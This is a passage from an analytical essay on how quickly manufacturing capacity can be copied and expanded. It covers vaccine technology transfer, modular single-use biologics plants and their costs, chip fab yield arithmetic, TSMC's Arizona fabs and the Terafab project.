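AstraZeneca made its vaccine in a large network of its own and contractors' plants. Nassim Farrokhzad, who leads its technology for finished biologic medicines, describes the work in Bioprocess Online's *Clues To Mapping A Crisis-Ready Tech Transfer Playbook* (2025). Materials were the worst bottleneck. Some disposable production parts took up to 24 months to arrive, so AstraZeneca ordered them as soon as it signed up a new plant. Because the plants used similar designs, some could lend each other parts, even if they had never done business together.

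Yields varied between AstraZeneca's plants despite good coordination. In January 2021 the company told European Union officials to expect about 60 percent fewer doses that quarter than planned, and blamed low yields at a plant in its European network. Pascal Soriot, its chief executive, said in a newspaper interview that the company's best plant got three times as much vaccine from a batch as its worst.

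Soriot also said the British supply chain had had similar problems but had started three months earlier, so there had been time to fix them. He was defending his company in a political dispute with the European Commission, which thought AstraZeneca should have used its British plants to make up the shortfall and later sued the company. But his explanation of the yields is plausible, because cells grow at different rates in different tanks and engineers may need many batches to find out why.

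Lonza was making mRNA, which is produced by enzymes rather than living cells. This removes one of the main sources of variation, so Lonza's faster start doesn't prove that it was better at technology transfer than AstraZeneca's partners.

### Comparability and Copy Exactly

Under Copy Exactly, Intel's engineers matched the machines and their settings first and the finished chip last. Comparability gives more weight to the product. A drug maker can use a different pump or a larger tank if it shows that the medicine is still highly similar. A transferred process is often what earlier sections called a standard design with local changes.

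Both approaches require more than final inspection. Intel wasn't satisfied with chips that passed their tests, and the Q5E guideline says that the routine tests for releasing a medicine are generally not enough to prove comparability. A result within the permitted limits can still be a warning sign if it falls outside the old plant's normal range. Companies may also have to test the same property with several methods, because a single method can miss a difference.

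The two approaches differ most in yield. Intel wanted to reproduce its yields, whereas comparability protects patients, who are unaffected by how many litres of cell culture went into a dose. AstraZeneca's lowest-yielding plant could have made a comparable vaccine while producing a third as much from each batch.

Drug makers can also find it harder to improve a process after copying it. Intel could approve a change for all its sites at once, but a drug maker may need permission from regulators in every country it supplies. The need for permission can help early on, because a fixed process is easier to copy. Later, it may discourage a company from making improvements that would raise output.

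### How much of the delay is review?

The FDA's review is a fairly small part of a normal transfer. To move production of an approved medicine, a company often has to file a supplement to its licence and wait for a decision. Under its *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, the agency aims to decide on 90 percent of these supplements within four months. It can add two months if the company sends major new information or leaves a plant off its list of manufacturing sites.

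A four-month FDA review would take up about 14 percent of McKinsey's typical transfer and around a fifth of Roche's, if both timelines include a review. Without the review, a Roche project would still take 14 to 17 months. By these figures, moving production to another company takes longer than the review does.

Similarly, McKinsey estimates that good organization could cut a transfer to eight to eleven months, and that flexible regulators might bring it down to six. Organization would therefore save 16 to 21 months, and regulatory flexibility another two to five.

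That maximum of five months doesn't include the time companies spend making PPQ batches, writing documents and preparing for inspections. A careful company would do some of this anyway, as Intel did without a regulator requiring it, so it is hard to say how much time the rules add. A plant that supplies several markets may also need more than one review. Portsmouth was making commercial batches in November 2020, but the European Union only approved it around the middle of 2021, according to BioPharm International's *CHMP Approves Manufacturing Scale Up for Spikevax*.

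Learning to run the process can take less time than a typical transfer suggests, at least for an experienced company. During the pandemic, Roche moved production of the drug substance for a COVID-19 treatment to its plant at Vacaville, California, in 123 days instead of nine months, so its staff must have learned what they needed for the transfer in that time. AstraZeneca's partners needed longer to get good yields, and Lonza was still tuning its lines after they opened, so some learning comes after a transfer is officially finished.

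Much of the usual two years or more is probably spent waiting for parts, for decisions or for staff who are busy with other products, rather than on review or learning. McKinsey says transfers often get little priority at either site. Companies normally have little reason to speed up the transfer of a new medicine, because its clinical trials take five to eight years and a plant that was ready before they ended would have nothing to sell.

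## Modular, prefabricated and single-use drug plants

Lonza installed Moderna's first line in eight months partly because it had room in an existing building. Some suppliers sell whole drug plants as a standard product, with cleanrooms delivered by ship and plastic bags instead of steel tanks. They promise short build times, but the first customer for one such design waited 32 months from order to opening. Samsung Biologics, a South Korean contract manufacturer, has since opened a very large conventional plant in less time.

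### Bags instead of steel tanks

The cells that make many biologics grow in a bioreactor, a tank that keeps them warm, stirred and supplied with oxygen. In a plant with steel tanks, pipes carry cleaning chemicals and then steam through each tank between batches. The company also has to validate the cleaning, which means proving that no harmful residue from one batch gets into the next.

In a single-use bioreactor, the cells grow in a sterile plastic bag inside a steel shell, and a magnetic drive turns a stirrer in the bag. Workers throw the bag away after each batch. *Approaches to Quality Risk Management When Using Single-Use Systems* explains that this removes the need to clean and steam-sterilize the equipment and to validate those steps. The plant also needs less pipework and less of the very pure water used for rinsing. *Continuous Manufacturing of Recombinant Drugs*, a review article,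 estimates that single-use plants can be 25 to 35 percent smaller and cost 30 to 40 percent less to qualify.

### Prefabricated cleanrooms

A cleanroom has filtered air and controlled pressure to keep dust and microbes away from the product. Contractors normally build cleanrooms on site. KUBio, a plant developed by the GE business now called Cytiva, comes as prefabricated modules instead. Pfizer ordered one with 62 modules for a site in China. According to GE, KUBio modules arrive 80 to 90 percent equipped, with the ventilation, all the piping and most of the utility machinery already installed.

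Cytiva's *The story of JHL* gives two reasons why a modular plant should be quick to build. Most of the basic design exists before a customer orders, and a factory can build the modules while contractors prepare the site. Modules can also arrive partly qualified, according to *Vaccine Production in Africa*. The owner still has to qualify the assembled plant and the process that runs in it.

### Scaling out and scaling up

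A company can scale up by building a larger tank, or scale out by adding more tanks of the same size. A larger tank usually costs less per litre, but engineers have to adapt the process to its size. Scaling out lets them keep a recipe that already works. *Evolving trends in mAb production processes* (Shukla, Wolfe and colleagues, 2017) describes Amgen's plant in Singapore, which uses six 2,000-litre single-use reactors. If one batch goes bad, the other five reactors are unaffected.

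The yearly output of such a plant is

output = reactor volume × titre × batches a year × recovery

where titre is the amount of medicine in each litre and recovery is the share that survives purification. Cytiva assumes 20 batches a year and 70 percent recovery. At 3 grams per litre, a KUBio with four 2,000-litre reactors can make 8,000 × 3 × 20 × 0.7 = 336,000 grams, or 336 kg, of antibody a year.

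A KUBio with only two of these reactors makes half as much as one with four. Adding the second pair increases the floor area by only about ten percent because all four reactors feed one purification line. Once that line is full, the company has to copy it too, and further growth gets more expensive.

### From delivery to licensed output

The Taiwanese company JHL Biotech bought the first KUBio for a site in Wuhan. GE and JHL announced the project on 25 September 2013. GE promised a working plant in 14 to 18 months, and the companies expected it to be fully operational in early 2015 (Pharmaceutical Processing World, *GE Healthcare Life Sciences to Build KUBio Modular Biopharmaceutical Factory*, 2013). But in September 2015 the components had only recently left Europe (Mckechnie, *Pills on Wheels*, 2015). JHL opened the plant in May 2016.

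The published build times are much shorter than 32 months. CPHI Online's *JHL Biotech opens innovative biosimilars manufacturing facility in China* gives 18 months, while BioPharma-Reporter's *Construction of JHL's GE fitted facility, Wuhan, China* (2016) gives just over a year. Both figures may be right if they run from the start of construction. JHL opened the plant about eight months after the parts were shipped, so assembly in Wuhan was fast and most of the delay came before shipping.

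JHL planned to make biosimilars, which are close copies of existing biologics, at the plant for late-stage trials and for sale. Even with the plant open, any medicine still in trials would have to finish them and win approval before JHL could sell it.

Later customers hoped to move faster. In September 2018, BeiGene, a cancer-drug company, chose a KUBio for Guangzhou and expected the first phase to be running in 2019, according to Chromatography Today's *BeiGene Selects GE Healthcare’s Off-the-Shelf Biologics Factory to Boost its Manufacturing Capacity* (2018). GEN reported that Lonza has since put a KUBio in the same business park.

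BioNTech, the German company that developed a COVID-19 vaccine with Pfizer, has its own modular design, the BioNTainer. It consists of shipping containers fitted out to make mRNA vaccines. The plant in Kigali, Rwanda, has two units, one for the mRNA and one for turning it into bulk vaccine. Its main dates so far are:

- February 2022: BioNTech presented the design, as Fortune (2022) reported.
- March 2023: the containers for the first unit reached Kigali, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.
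- December 2023: BioNTech inaugurated the site. It planned to finish the buildings in 2024 and begin test production in 2025, according to BioPharma Boardroom's *BioNTech Hits Milestone with mRNA Vaccine Facility in Rwanda* (2023).
- October 2025: the European Investment Bank and the European Commission provided $110 million to help turn the site into a commercial plant, as Onukwue (2025), in *BioNTech secures $110 million for Rwanda vaccine plant*, reported.

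Kigali was therefore still not a commercial plant 31 months after the first containers arrived. The main cause may be the vaccines rather than the containers. The bank expects the plant to make vaccines against malaria, tuberculosis, HIV and mpox, which BioNTech can't sell until regulators approve them. BioNTech's Melbourne plant, which also uses the BioNTainer design, avoids this problem because it serves researchers and clinical trials. It opened in November 2026, according to LabOnline's *BioNTech opens mRNA manufacturing facility at La Trobe*.

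The German company Evotec calls its modular plants J.PODs and describes them as separate cleanroom pods inside an ordinary hall. Pumps continuously feed fresh nutrients to the cells and draw off the product for weeks at a time. The J.POD in Toulouse, France, has worked only for Sandoz, a maker of biosimilars, since July 2024, according to Bionity's *Evotec and Sandoz agree on potential sale of Just* (2025). Sandoz bought the site and a licence to the technology in December 2025. Evotec (2025) said the payments could exceed $650 million, plus royalties on up to ten medicines. Sandoz evidently values the design, but the sale gives little indication of how fast Evotec could build another J.POD or get its products approved.

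### Samsung Biologics' large plants

Samsung Biologics makes medicines for other companies at Songdo, South Korea. Its fourth plant has a capacity of 240,000 litres and its fifth 180,000. Matching the fifth plant's capacity would take 90 reactors with 2,000-litre bags, or about 23 of the largest KUBios in Cytiva's table.

Samsung planned to build Plant 5 in 24 months, its shortest construction time yet. World Pharma Today reported that the company credited a standardized design and experience from its first four plants. According to Samsung Biologics' *Plant 5* (2025), the plant opened on schedule in April 2025. Even counting from the project's announcement in early 2023, it took at most 28 months, less than JHL's much smaller plant.

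Some of the speed came from a business decision. Samsung had planned to finish Plant 5 in September 2025 but moved the date up by about five months because it had won more contracts, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Biologics 2nd Bio Campus*. Samsung plans three more plants of the same size.

Plant 4 is harder to time because it opened in stages. It began partial operation on 1 October 2022, and Samsung completed it in June 2023. It was still ramping up in the first quarter of 2025, when Plants 1 to 3 were full, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Samsung Biologics reports Q1 2025 net profit more than doubles*. By then, the ramp-up had lasted longer than the planned construction of Plant 5. A contract manufacturer has to win customers for a new plant, then transfer each medicine and get it approved there, so a standard building shortens only part of the work.

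For the same reason, a plant has no single approval date. In October 2017, the FDA licensed the first antibody made at Plant 2, according to BioWorld's *Other news to note* (2017). Without similar dates for Plants 4 and 5, it is impossible to tell whether the newer one got its first medicine approved any sooner.

### Single-use and steel at the same output

*A Single-use Strategy to Enable Manufacturing of Affordable Biologics* (Jacquemart, Vandersluis and colleagues, 2016) cites a model of a plant with thirty 2,000-litre disposable reactors. The table adds Cytiva's assumptions about output and spreads the capital cost over ten years, ignoring interest.

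| | Single-use | Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Total reactor volume (litres) | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Antibody output (kg a year) | 2,520 | 2,520 |
| Capital cost (million dollars) | 250 | 352 |
| Capital cost per litre | $4,200 | $5,900 |
| Capital cost per gram over ten years | $9.90 | $14.00 |

The single-use plant saves $102 million in capital, or $10.2 million a year. Thirty reactors make 600 batches a year, so the saving is about $17,000 a batch. The steel plant is cheaper if bags and other disposable parts cost over $17,000 a batch more than the company saves on cleaning. If the plant makes half as many batches, this break-even point doubles to $34,000. Single-use plants are therefore most attractive to companies that don't expect to run them at full capacity.

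The capital figures come from a consultancy's model, and employees of a single-use equipment supplier wrote the article. *Plant Molecular Farming* gives about 220 million euros for single-use and 300 million for steel at the same volume, but these figures are so similar to the article's that they may come from the same model. Real plants can cost more. Samsung budgeted 1.9 trillion won for Plant 5, according to World Pharma Today's *Samsung Biologics announces construction of Plant 5*. That is roughly $8,000 per litre, though construction prices had risen by then and the budget may cover more than the model does.

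Estimates of running costs disagree. In one model cited by Jacquemart and colleagues, single-use plants cost 22 percent less to run per gram, mainly because they need less labour, energy and maintenance. In another, a single-use plant with two 1,000-litre reactors costs a million euros more to run but saves 11 million in capital. The article calls the capital saving annual, but 11 million a year seems far too much for such a small plant. If the saving is made once and the extra running cost is yearly, the extra cost cancels out the saving after 11 years. Cytiva, which sells single-use bags, found that disposable equipment raised the cost of a batch by 25 to 29 percent for medicines made by microbes.

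Savings also depend on how much a plant makes. *End‐to‐end continuous bioprocessing*, a modelling study, found that continuous single-use plants could make antibodies for about 35 percent less than steel batch plants at 100 to 500 kg a year. At one to three tonnes a year, the difference was about ten percent either way, because the continuous plant needed several parallel production lines. Single-use batch plants could compete with continuous ones only at 100 kg a year. The capital saving in the table is for 2.5 tonnes a year, so it may not make the medicine any cheaper.

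The evidence on build time is weaker and comes mostly from suppliers and the trade press. Cytiva claims that single-use plants take 9 to 12 months to reach the market, compared with 24 months for steel plants. *Drug Discovery News* reports that they can be commissioned 12 to 18 months sooner. JHL's experience is a reason to be sceptical, although JHL was the first customer for a new design. *Vaccine Production in Africa* allows about five years for a vaccine plant, from defining the project to approval. Saving 12 to 18 months would shorten that timeline by 20 to 30 percent.

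### Reactor size, bags and idle plants

Companies can run a whole process in disposable equipment only up to about 2,000 litres, according to *Single-Use Technology Today* (Schmidhalter, Eibl and Eibl, 2025). The largest single-use reactors hold 6,000 litres. About three quarters of biopharmaceutical plants are hybrids, which combine disposable parts with steel or glass. Many microbes grow so fast that single-use reactors can't supply enough oxygen or remove enough heat.

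Continuous production could increase the output of small reactors. Jacquemart and colleagues describe a design with a 100-litre reactor that would make 5 kg of antibody in ten days, or 120 kg a year over 24 runs. A conventional process would need a reactor about 20 times as large. The design was hypothetical and relied partly on laboratory results.

A single-use plant also depends on its suppliers for as long as it operates. The 60,000-litre plant would need 600 large bags a year, plus tubing, filters and smaller bags. Ten copies would need ten times as many, so bag makers would have to expand too. During the pandemic, shortages delayed other medicines and suppliers raised prices sharply. Changing supplier is difficult because bags and connectors often fit only one company's equipment, and the plant would have to requalify after the switch. Sterilization can also be a bottleneck because most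 suppliers use gamma rays from cobalt-60, which is in short supply. Some suppliers are considering X-rays instead.

Bags also make automation harder. Humbird pointed out in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that people unpack, connect and remove them by hand, and argued that this fits badly with plans for fully automatic plants. Schmidhalter and colleagues list manual handling as a weakness too. Better robots might solve the problem, but a steel tank cleaned through fixed pipes is easier to automate today.

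Building a plant quickly is of little use if demand disappears. In September 2026, BioNTech said it would close three German plants and one in Singapore after failing to find a buyer, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *BioNTech, Almanya ve Singapur'daki üretim tesislerini kapatıyor*. The closures include Marburg, where BioNTech built the BioNTainer prototypes. Lrytas' *COVID-19 vakcinų bumas baigėsi?* (2026) reports that the company had already warned in May of excess capacity.

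### Rules for repeated designs

The FDA's PreCheck pilot may help companies that build modular plants. FDA staff review a plant's design and equipment before it opens, and the company puts information about the site in a master file that the agency can assess before it receives any medicine application. The FDA chose seven participants in 2026 and says the programme can also allow earlier inspections. FDA Law Blog's *Who Qualifies for the New FDA PreCheck Pilot Program?* lists modular and prefabricated construction among the innovations that interest the agency. But PreCheck covers only new sites in the United States, and each file describes one site, so a second plant with the same design would presumably need its own file, though reviewers might get through it faster.

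Other reforms deal with small production units at many locations, such as hospitals that make cell therapies for their own patients. The FDA is considering this kind of production in its FRAME initiative, according to *Implementation of a quality management system for decentralized manufacturing*. Britain introduced a licence for modular manufacturing in January 2025. *Design strategies and equipment requirements for efficient process development* describes a proposal for one central site to hold the manufacturing licence and oversee the others. The sites would still have to show that their products were comparable.

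The European Union's new pharmaceutical law also covers decentralized manufacturing. EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* gave 2026 as the expected year of entry into force, with a transition period until 2028. In March, Van Bael & Bellis (2026) reported that the final votes were due in the autumn.

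## Why leading-edge chip fabs are harder to copy

Samsung Biologics opened its fifth plant at most 28 months after announcing it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips, took three to four years to bring its first Arizona fab from groundbreaking to volume production. It was copying a process it had already run in Taiwan for more than two years. However, the Arizona fab's early yield was reportedly higher than in Taiwan.

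### Chips, batteries, displays and drugs

The table compares a leading-edge logic fab, which makes processors for phones, computers and AI servers, with the other kinds of plant. The figure for the wait for chip equipment comes from *Intel's Leading-Edge Buildout* by Moor Insights & Strategy, which has Intel as a client. The cost of a fab is based on TSMC's latest plan to spend another $100 billion on at least four fabs and some packaging plants in Arizona (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*), so a single fab should cost less than a quarter of that. The chip industry's step count, feature size and cycle time are commonly used round figures. The other columns draw on LG's cell process, SK On and Hyundai's plant in Bartow County, BOE's Hefei fab, Canon Tokki's evaporators and Samsung's Plant 5.

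| | Logic chips | Battery cells | Display panels | Biologic medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process steps | 1,000 or more | 15 main stages | Four main steps, each with many smaller ones | Cell growth, purification and filling |
| Smallest feature | About 20 nanometres | No printed pattern | A few microns | No printed pattern |
| Cost of one plant | Up to $25 billion | $5 billion | $6.25 billion | About $1.4 billion |
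| Time from start to finished unit | About three months | Two weeks or more | Probably days to weeks | About 18 days in the reactor, then purification and tests |
| Wait for critical equipment | 18–24 months | 3–6 months to build, at least 6 more to install and accept | About two years for OLED evaporators in 2016 | Up to 24 months for some disposable parts in the pandemic |
| Suppliers of that equipment | One for EUV machines | Several | One dominant supplier of OLED evaporators | Several, but parts often don't interchange |

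The table's first row exaggerates the difference in the number of steps, because chipmakers count small operations while LG's fifteen stages are broad. OLED makers also depended on one supplier, Canon Tokki, and waited as long for its machines as chipmakers did for theirs. But only chip fabs, among the plants in the table, combine so many steps with such small features and such a long wait for the finished product.

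### Yield arithmetic

Suppose a product goes through *n* steps and each step succeeds with probability *p*. If any failure ruins the product, then

yield = *p*^*n*

If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, a 140-step process yields about 87 percent and a 1,000-step process about 37 percent. To yield 90 percent over 1,000 steps, the average step can fail only about once in 9,500 attempts. LG's fifteen battery stages could reach the same yield with an average of about one failure in 140 attempts per stage.

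In real fabs, a failure doesn't always ruin a chip. If engineers notice a bad lithography exposure in time, they can strip off the light-sensitive coating and repeat the step. Designers add spare circuits to memory to replace faulty ones, and a company can sell a processor with one faulty core as a cheaper model. Failures also aren't independent, because one badly adjusted machine can spoil hundreds of wafers in a row.

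The step model also ignores the size of the chip. Chipmakers more often use the formula that also applies to LCD panels:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

Here defect density means the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The two models are closely related. If step *i* leaves an average of *d*ᵢ fatal defects per square centimetre, a chip of area *A* survives that step with probability e^(−*Ad*ᵢ). Multiplying the probabilities for all the steps adds their defect densities, which gives the formula above. A success rate of 99.9 percent per step therefore holds for only one size of chip.

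In a fab with 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, the yield is about 90 percent for a phone processor of 100 square millimetres but only 45 percent for an AI processor of 800 square millimetres.

Because chips are so small, a chip fab can tolerate a defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre, which is tens of thousands of times what a fab making 65-inch LCDs can tolerate at a 97 percent yield. Even that density is hard to achieve, because a speck far too small to harm a television can break a line 20 nanometres wide, so many more specks are fatal to a chip.

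This model assumes that defects fall at random, but they tend to cluster. Several defects on one chip do no more harm than one, so the formula can underestimate yield. It also leaves out faults in the design or the recipe, which affect every chip however clean the fab is.

### A three-month wait for results

If engineers had to wait for finished chips, they would get about four rounds of trial and correction a year, compared with up to 26 on a battery line. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month would have 60,000 unfinished wafers by the time the first was ready to test. If an early step were slightly wrong, all of them might have the same fault.

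Engineers can learn sooner by testing wafers partway through the process, as Intel did under Copy Exactly, and by trying different settings on different wafers at the same time. But some problems appear only in a complete chip, when a change at one step affects another hundreds of steps later.

Much of the three months is waiting time. The machines are so expensive that companies keep them busy, so wafers have to queue. A new fab could get results faster by running fewer wafers or processing experimental wafers first, but it would have fewer chips to sell.

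A long process also leaves many wafers exposed when something goes wrong. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that in 2025 an outage at a gas supplier sent impure gas into TSMC's Arizona fab, which had to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars. It also cites an estimate that the fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million. TSMC hasn't published the details, so it isn't clear how much of the fall the outage caused. TSMC uses in-house gas systems in Taiwan, so the Arizona fab was not an exact copy in this respect.

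### One supplier of EUV machines

Lithography machines print a chip's patterns with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the wavelength the previous generation of machines used. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with extremely smooth mirrors. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines. It spent decades developing them with specialized suppliers such as the German optics company Zeiss, and a new competitor would have to do much of the same work.

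A chipmaker that orders an EUV machine today can expect it in 18 to 24 months, according to Moor Insights & Strategy, and must then install and qualify it. This may not delay a single fab, because the company can order the machine before construction begins. The wait would be a bigger problem if many companies wanted extra fabs at once, because they would all be in the same queue for ASML's machines, and ASML could expand only as fast as its suppliers did.

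Chipmakers don't always need the newest EUV machines. Intel has already used ASML's latest type, High-NA, for some layers of a processor in volume production. TSMC doesn't plan to adopt it until 2030, when its chief executive, C. C. Wei, expects the technology to be mature and affordable, according to Wallstreetcn's report on the company's October 2026 earnings call. TSMC still needs ordinary EUV machines, but by waiting it avoids mastering another new tool at the same time.

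### New process generations

A company that can make one generation of chips has to relearn part of the job for the next. Intel's 18A process introduced a new type of transistor and moved the power wires to the back of the wafer. Its successor, 14A, is another big step. Intel can reuse its buildings, water and gas systems, and many of its machines, but engineers have to develop new recipes and find new causes of defects.

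Moor Insights & Strategy argues that fabs are not standardized enough for anyone to "copy-&-paste" them. That seems too strong, since Intel reported that its copies performed well in the 1990s. The argument is more convincing for a company that changes its process with each new fab.

Chipmakers can build new fabs for existing processes. Wei said in October that TSMC would add another fab for its 3-nanometre process in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028. (Names such as "3-nanometre" identify a generation and no longer describe the size of any part of the chip.) Older fabs are easier to copy, but customers pay most for the newest processes, so a company that copied only its oldest and best-understood fab would eventually lose business.

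### TSMC's first Arizona fab

In Arizona, TSMC began with the easier option. Its first fab there uses a 4-nanometre process that was mature by the time it arrived:

- 2020: TSMC announced that it would build in the United States.
- 2021: construction began in Phoenix, according to the blog post Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026).
- December 2022: TSMC held a ceremony for the arrival of the first tools.
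- April 2024: the fab started making engineering wafers, which are test wafers for tuning the process. Wei called the yield "very good" in Silicon UK's *TSMC Arizona Chip Plant Yields 4 Percent Higher Than Taiwan*.
- October 2024: Rick Cassidy, the head of the Arizona business, said its early yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan.
- Early 2025: TSMC's revised date for volume production. The original target was 2024.

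In the Phoenix area, TSMC took at least 36 months from the start of construction to volume production, compared with VerWey's average of about 22 months for chip fabs. Intel was no faster with Fab 52 in the same area. The fab was part of a 2021 investment plan and began making chips in late 2025, though Intel was developing a new process at the same time.

TSMC's delays in Arizona came mostly from construction and installation. Fortune (2024) reported that the company couldn't find enough skilled people to install the equipment, and that disputes over safety and management lasted until it reached an agreement with construction unions in late 2023. American permits also take about twice as long as Taiwanese ones, according to Patel and colleagues. TSMC brought in contractors who had built its fabs in Taiwan, and three of the five main construction companies in Arizona were Taiwanese.

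The yield is good evidence that TSMC transferred the process successfully, but a four-point lead doesn't prove that Arizona is better at making chips. Patel and colleagues point out that most of Arizona's early output was chips of around 100 square millimetres, while the fab in Tainan, Taiwan, was also making AI processors of nearly 800. If both fabs had 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, the formula above would give a four-point gap even if Tainan's chips were only 45 square millimetres larger. Cassidy may have allowed for this, but if he compared all the chips each fab made, Arizona's lead could come entirely from making smaller chips.

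Another report makes it more likely that the copy simply matched the original. In September, TrendForce (2024) cited sources who put the trial yield at about the same level as in southern Taiwan. Borecraft gives a later yield of about 92 percent but doesn't identify its source.

Even matching Taiwan is impressive for a new fab in another country, given LG's early scrap problems in Poland. TSMC had several advantages over LG, including customers who wanted the chips and a process that had already been in volume production for more than two years.

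TSMC had also learned from a bad experience with WaferTech, a fab it set up in Washington state in 1996 with three of its customers. Costs exceeded almost every estimate, and the fab took four years to run normally. Even then, its profit margin was 20 to 25 percent lower than in Taiwan on the same products. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said the company was much better prepared for Arizona, but he still expected American chips to be too expensive to compete.

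So far he has been right about the higher cost but not about the demand. Borecraft reports that the Arizona business made a profit after about $1.25 billion in losses, and that AMD's chief executive said chips from there cost 5 to 20 percent more. Customers will evidently pay this for a supply outside Taiwan, but the fab would do less well if they chose on price alone.

### Later phases in Arizona

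The next fabs will show how much of the delay came from being first. The schedule below combines Wei's October statement, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), and earlier targets from Fortune and TrendForce.

| Fab | Process | Earlier target for production | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 nm | 2024, then early 2025 | Ramping up and profitable |
| 2 | 3 nm | 2026, then 2027 or 2028 | Installing tools, volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
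| 3 | 2 nm or newer | By the end of the decade | First tools due in September 2027 |
| 4 | — | — | Preparing the site |

TSMC took about 25 months to go from the 2022 tool ceremony at its first fab to volume production. At the second fab, it began installing tools in the fourth quarter of 2026 and plans to reach volume production nine to twelve months later, less than half the time, even though the fab will use a newer process. The comparison may overstate the planned improvement, since the 2022 ceremony could have marked the arrival of only a few machines.

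If the third fab were equally quick, it would start volume production between June and September 2028. It would need another new process, but TSMC would have local staff who had already started up two fabs and contractors who know the site.

A shortage of experienced people may come to limit how many fabs TSMC can build at once. Wei says the company has nearly 25 projects under way around the world. Patel and colleagues note that a limited number of Taiwanese engineers are available to start up fabs abroad. About 87 percent of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan, and each engineer it sends to Arizona has to leave their work in Taiwan.

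### Terafab

In March 2026 Elon Musk announced Terafab, a project to make chips for Tesla's cars and robots and for data centres that SpaceX, his rocket company, wants to put in orbit. Intel joined in April. Tesla built its Shanghai plants very quickly, but other companies made the battery cells, whereas Musk's companies want to make the Terafab chips themselves, in Texas.

The project has two sites. A research fab at Tesla's Austin campus will cost about $3 billion and make a few thousand wafers a month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla to Spend $3 Billion on Chip Fab, Taps Intel for Support* (2026). The main complex will be in rural Grimes County, northwest of Houston. It is supposed to cover more than 100 million square feet and combine logic and memory production, packaging and testing, which chip companies normally do in separate plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's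 massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*.

These plans could still change. A public notice in May put the initial investment in Grimes County at $55 billion or more (Bloomberg Law, *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant*, 2026). In August the companies announced a first phase of $16.8 billion. According to Electrek (2026), SpaceX's share-sale prospectus described only a "general framework" with Tesla and left the timelines and spending to later agreements. SpaceX also warned investors that neither Tesla nor Intel was obliged to stay with the project.

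By late September, however, builders had poured concrete foundations at the Texas site, according to Jin (2026), *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*.

On Tesla's earnings call on 21 October, Musk said the Austin fab would start commissioning tools in the first half of 2027 and make its first test chip around May or June, if all went well. He aimed for volume production of a useful chip in the third quarter of 2028, as 东方财富网's *马斯克：Terafab自研芯片工厂项目进展迅速* (2026) reported. The Austin fab is small, so "volume production" there could mean far fewer chips than at a TSMC fab.

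The chip analyst Peddie had given an earlier schedule in August, in *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab*. He expected small batches from Austin in late 2026 or early 2027, first chips from Grimes County in late 2027 and volume production in 2028. Musk's date for a first test chip is already several months later than Peddie's date for small batches. Peddie doesn't explain the basis for his dates, so they may come from the companies' own plans. He also cites a New York Times analysis of more than 600 of Musk's public predictions and commitments, which found that Musk had delivered fewer than one in five as promised.

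The late-2027 date for Grimes County looks especially ambitious because it allows about 15 months from the first foundations to the first chips. TSMC took at least 27 months to get from groundbreaking to engineering wafers in Arizona, using a process it already knew.

Getting equipment in time could also be a problem. To have an EUV machine in Austin by June 2027, a company would have had to order it by December 2025, three months before Musk launched Terafab. Terafab could still meet the June date if it had ordered a machine in time, if Intel or another company gave one up, or if the first test chip didn't need EUV.

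Terafab's task is also harder because it plans to license Intel's 14A process, which Intel is still developing. Moor Insights & Strategy reports that Intel expects trial production of its own 14A chips in the second half of 2027 and high-volume production for outside customers in 2028. Terafab would therefore be trying to copy a fab whose engineers were still learning to run it. According to Peddie, Intel will provide the technology but won't operate the plant.

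Musk's companies are trying to hire some of the missing experience. *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager* (Zafar, 2026) reports that they recruited Gary Jiang, who had spent 18 years at Intel running fabs in Arizona. An experienced manager can avoid many mistakes in planning a fab's start-up, but Terafab will also need large teams of engineers who know individual parts of the process.

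TSMC could supply such teams, and in October Wei confirmed that it was discussing the use of Terafab's capacity. He said any such fab "has to be run by TSMC", but Musk had said a week earlier that his own companies would build and operate Terafab and that TSMC might sublease part of it, according to *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab* (Zhang, 2026). If TSMC did run a fab there, a fast start would be better evidence of how well Musk's companies can put up a building than of how quickly a newcomer can learn to make chips.

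### Physical limits, business choices and know-how

Some of the obstacles are physical. A leading-edge chip needs a great many steps, and each takes time even if no wafer has to queue. EUV machines also take a long time to build and adjust. Better technology may help a little. Intel hopes that High-NA machines will replace some multi-step sequences with fewer steps, which would shorten production time.

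Many of the other delays come from business decisions. Companies accept long queues of wafers to keep their machines busy, and change processes because customers want better chips. ASML could build more machines if it and its suppliers were confident enough of future orders to expand in advance. Moor Insights & Strategy points out that fabs also compete with AI data centres for construction crews. More money would help with all of these delays, though training crews and expanding suppliers would still take years. But a company can't get permits faster just by spending more.

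A lack of know-how seems to have been the main obstacle in Arizona. TSMC had the money, the customers and a proven process, but it lost time because too few people there could install the tools. It solved this by bringing in people from Taiwan, which worked for one fab but would be harder for ten. Terafab has a harder problem because it has no working fab of its own to send people from.

If TSMC's second Arizona fab meets its schedule, experience will have cut the time from the first tools to volume production by at least half. The remaining nine to twelve months will be harder to shorten. With a three-month production cycle, engineers need at least six months to make and test a chip, correct the process, and make and test another.

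## How fast battery and display capacity has grown

TSMC plans to open its second Arizona fab about two and a half years after its first. World capacity for making lithium-ion cells has at times doubled in about half that time, mainly because Chinese companies started many plants at once. Growth has since slowed, and more than half of that capacity is now idle. Display makers also quickly added capacity for the largest glass sheets, but total display capacity has grown far more slowly.

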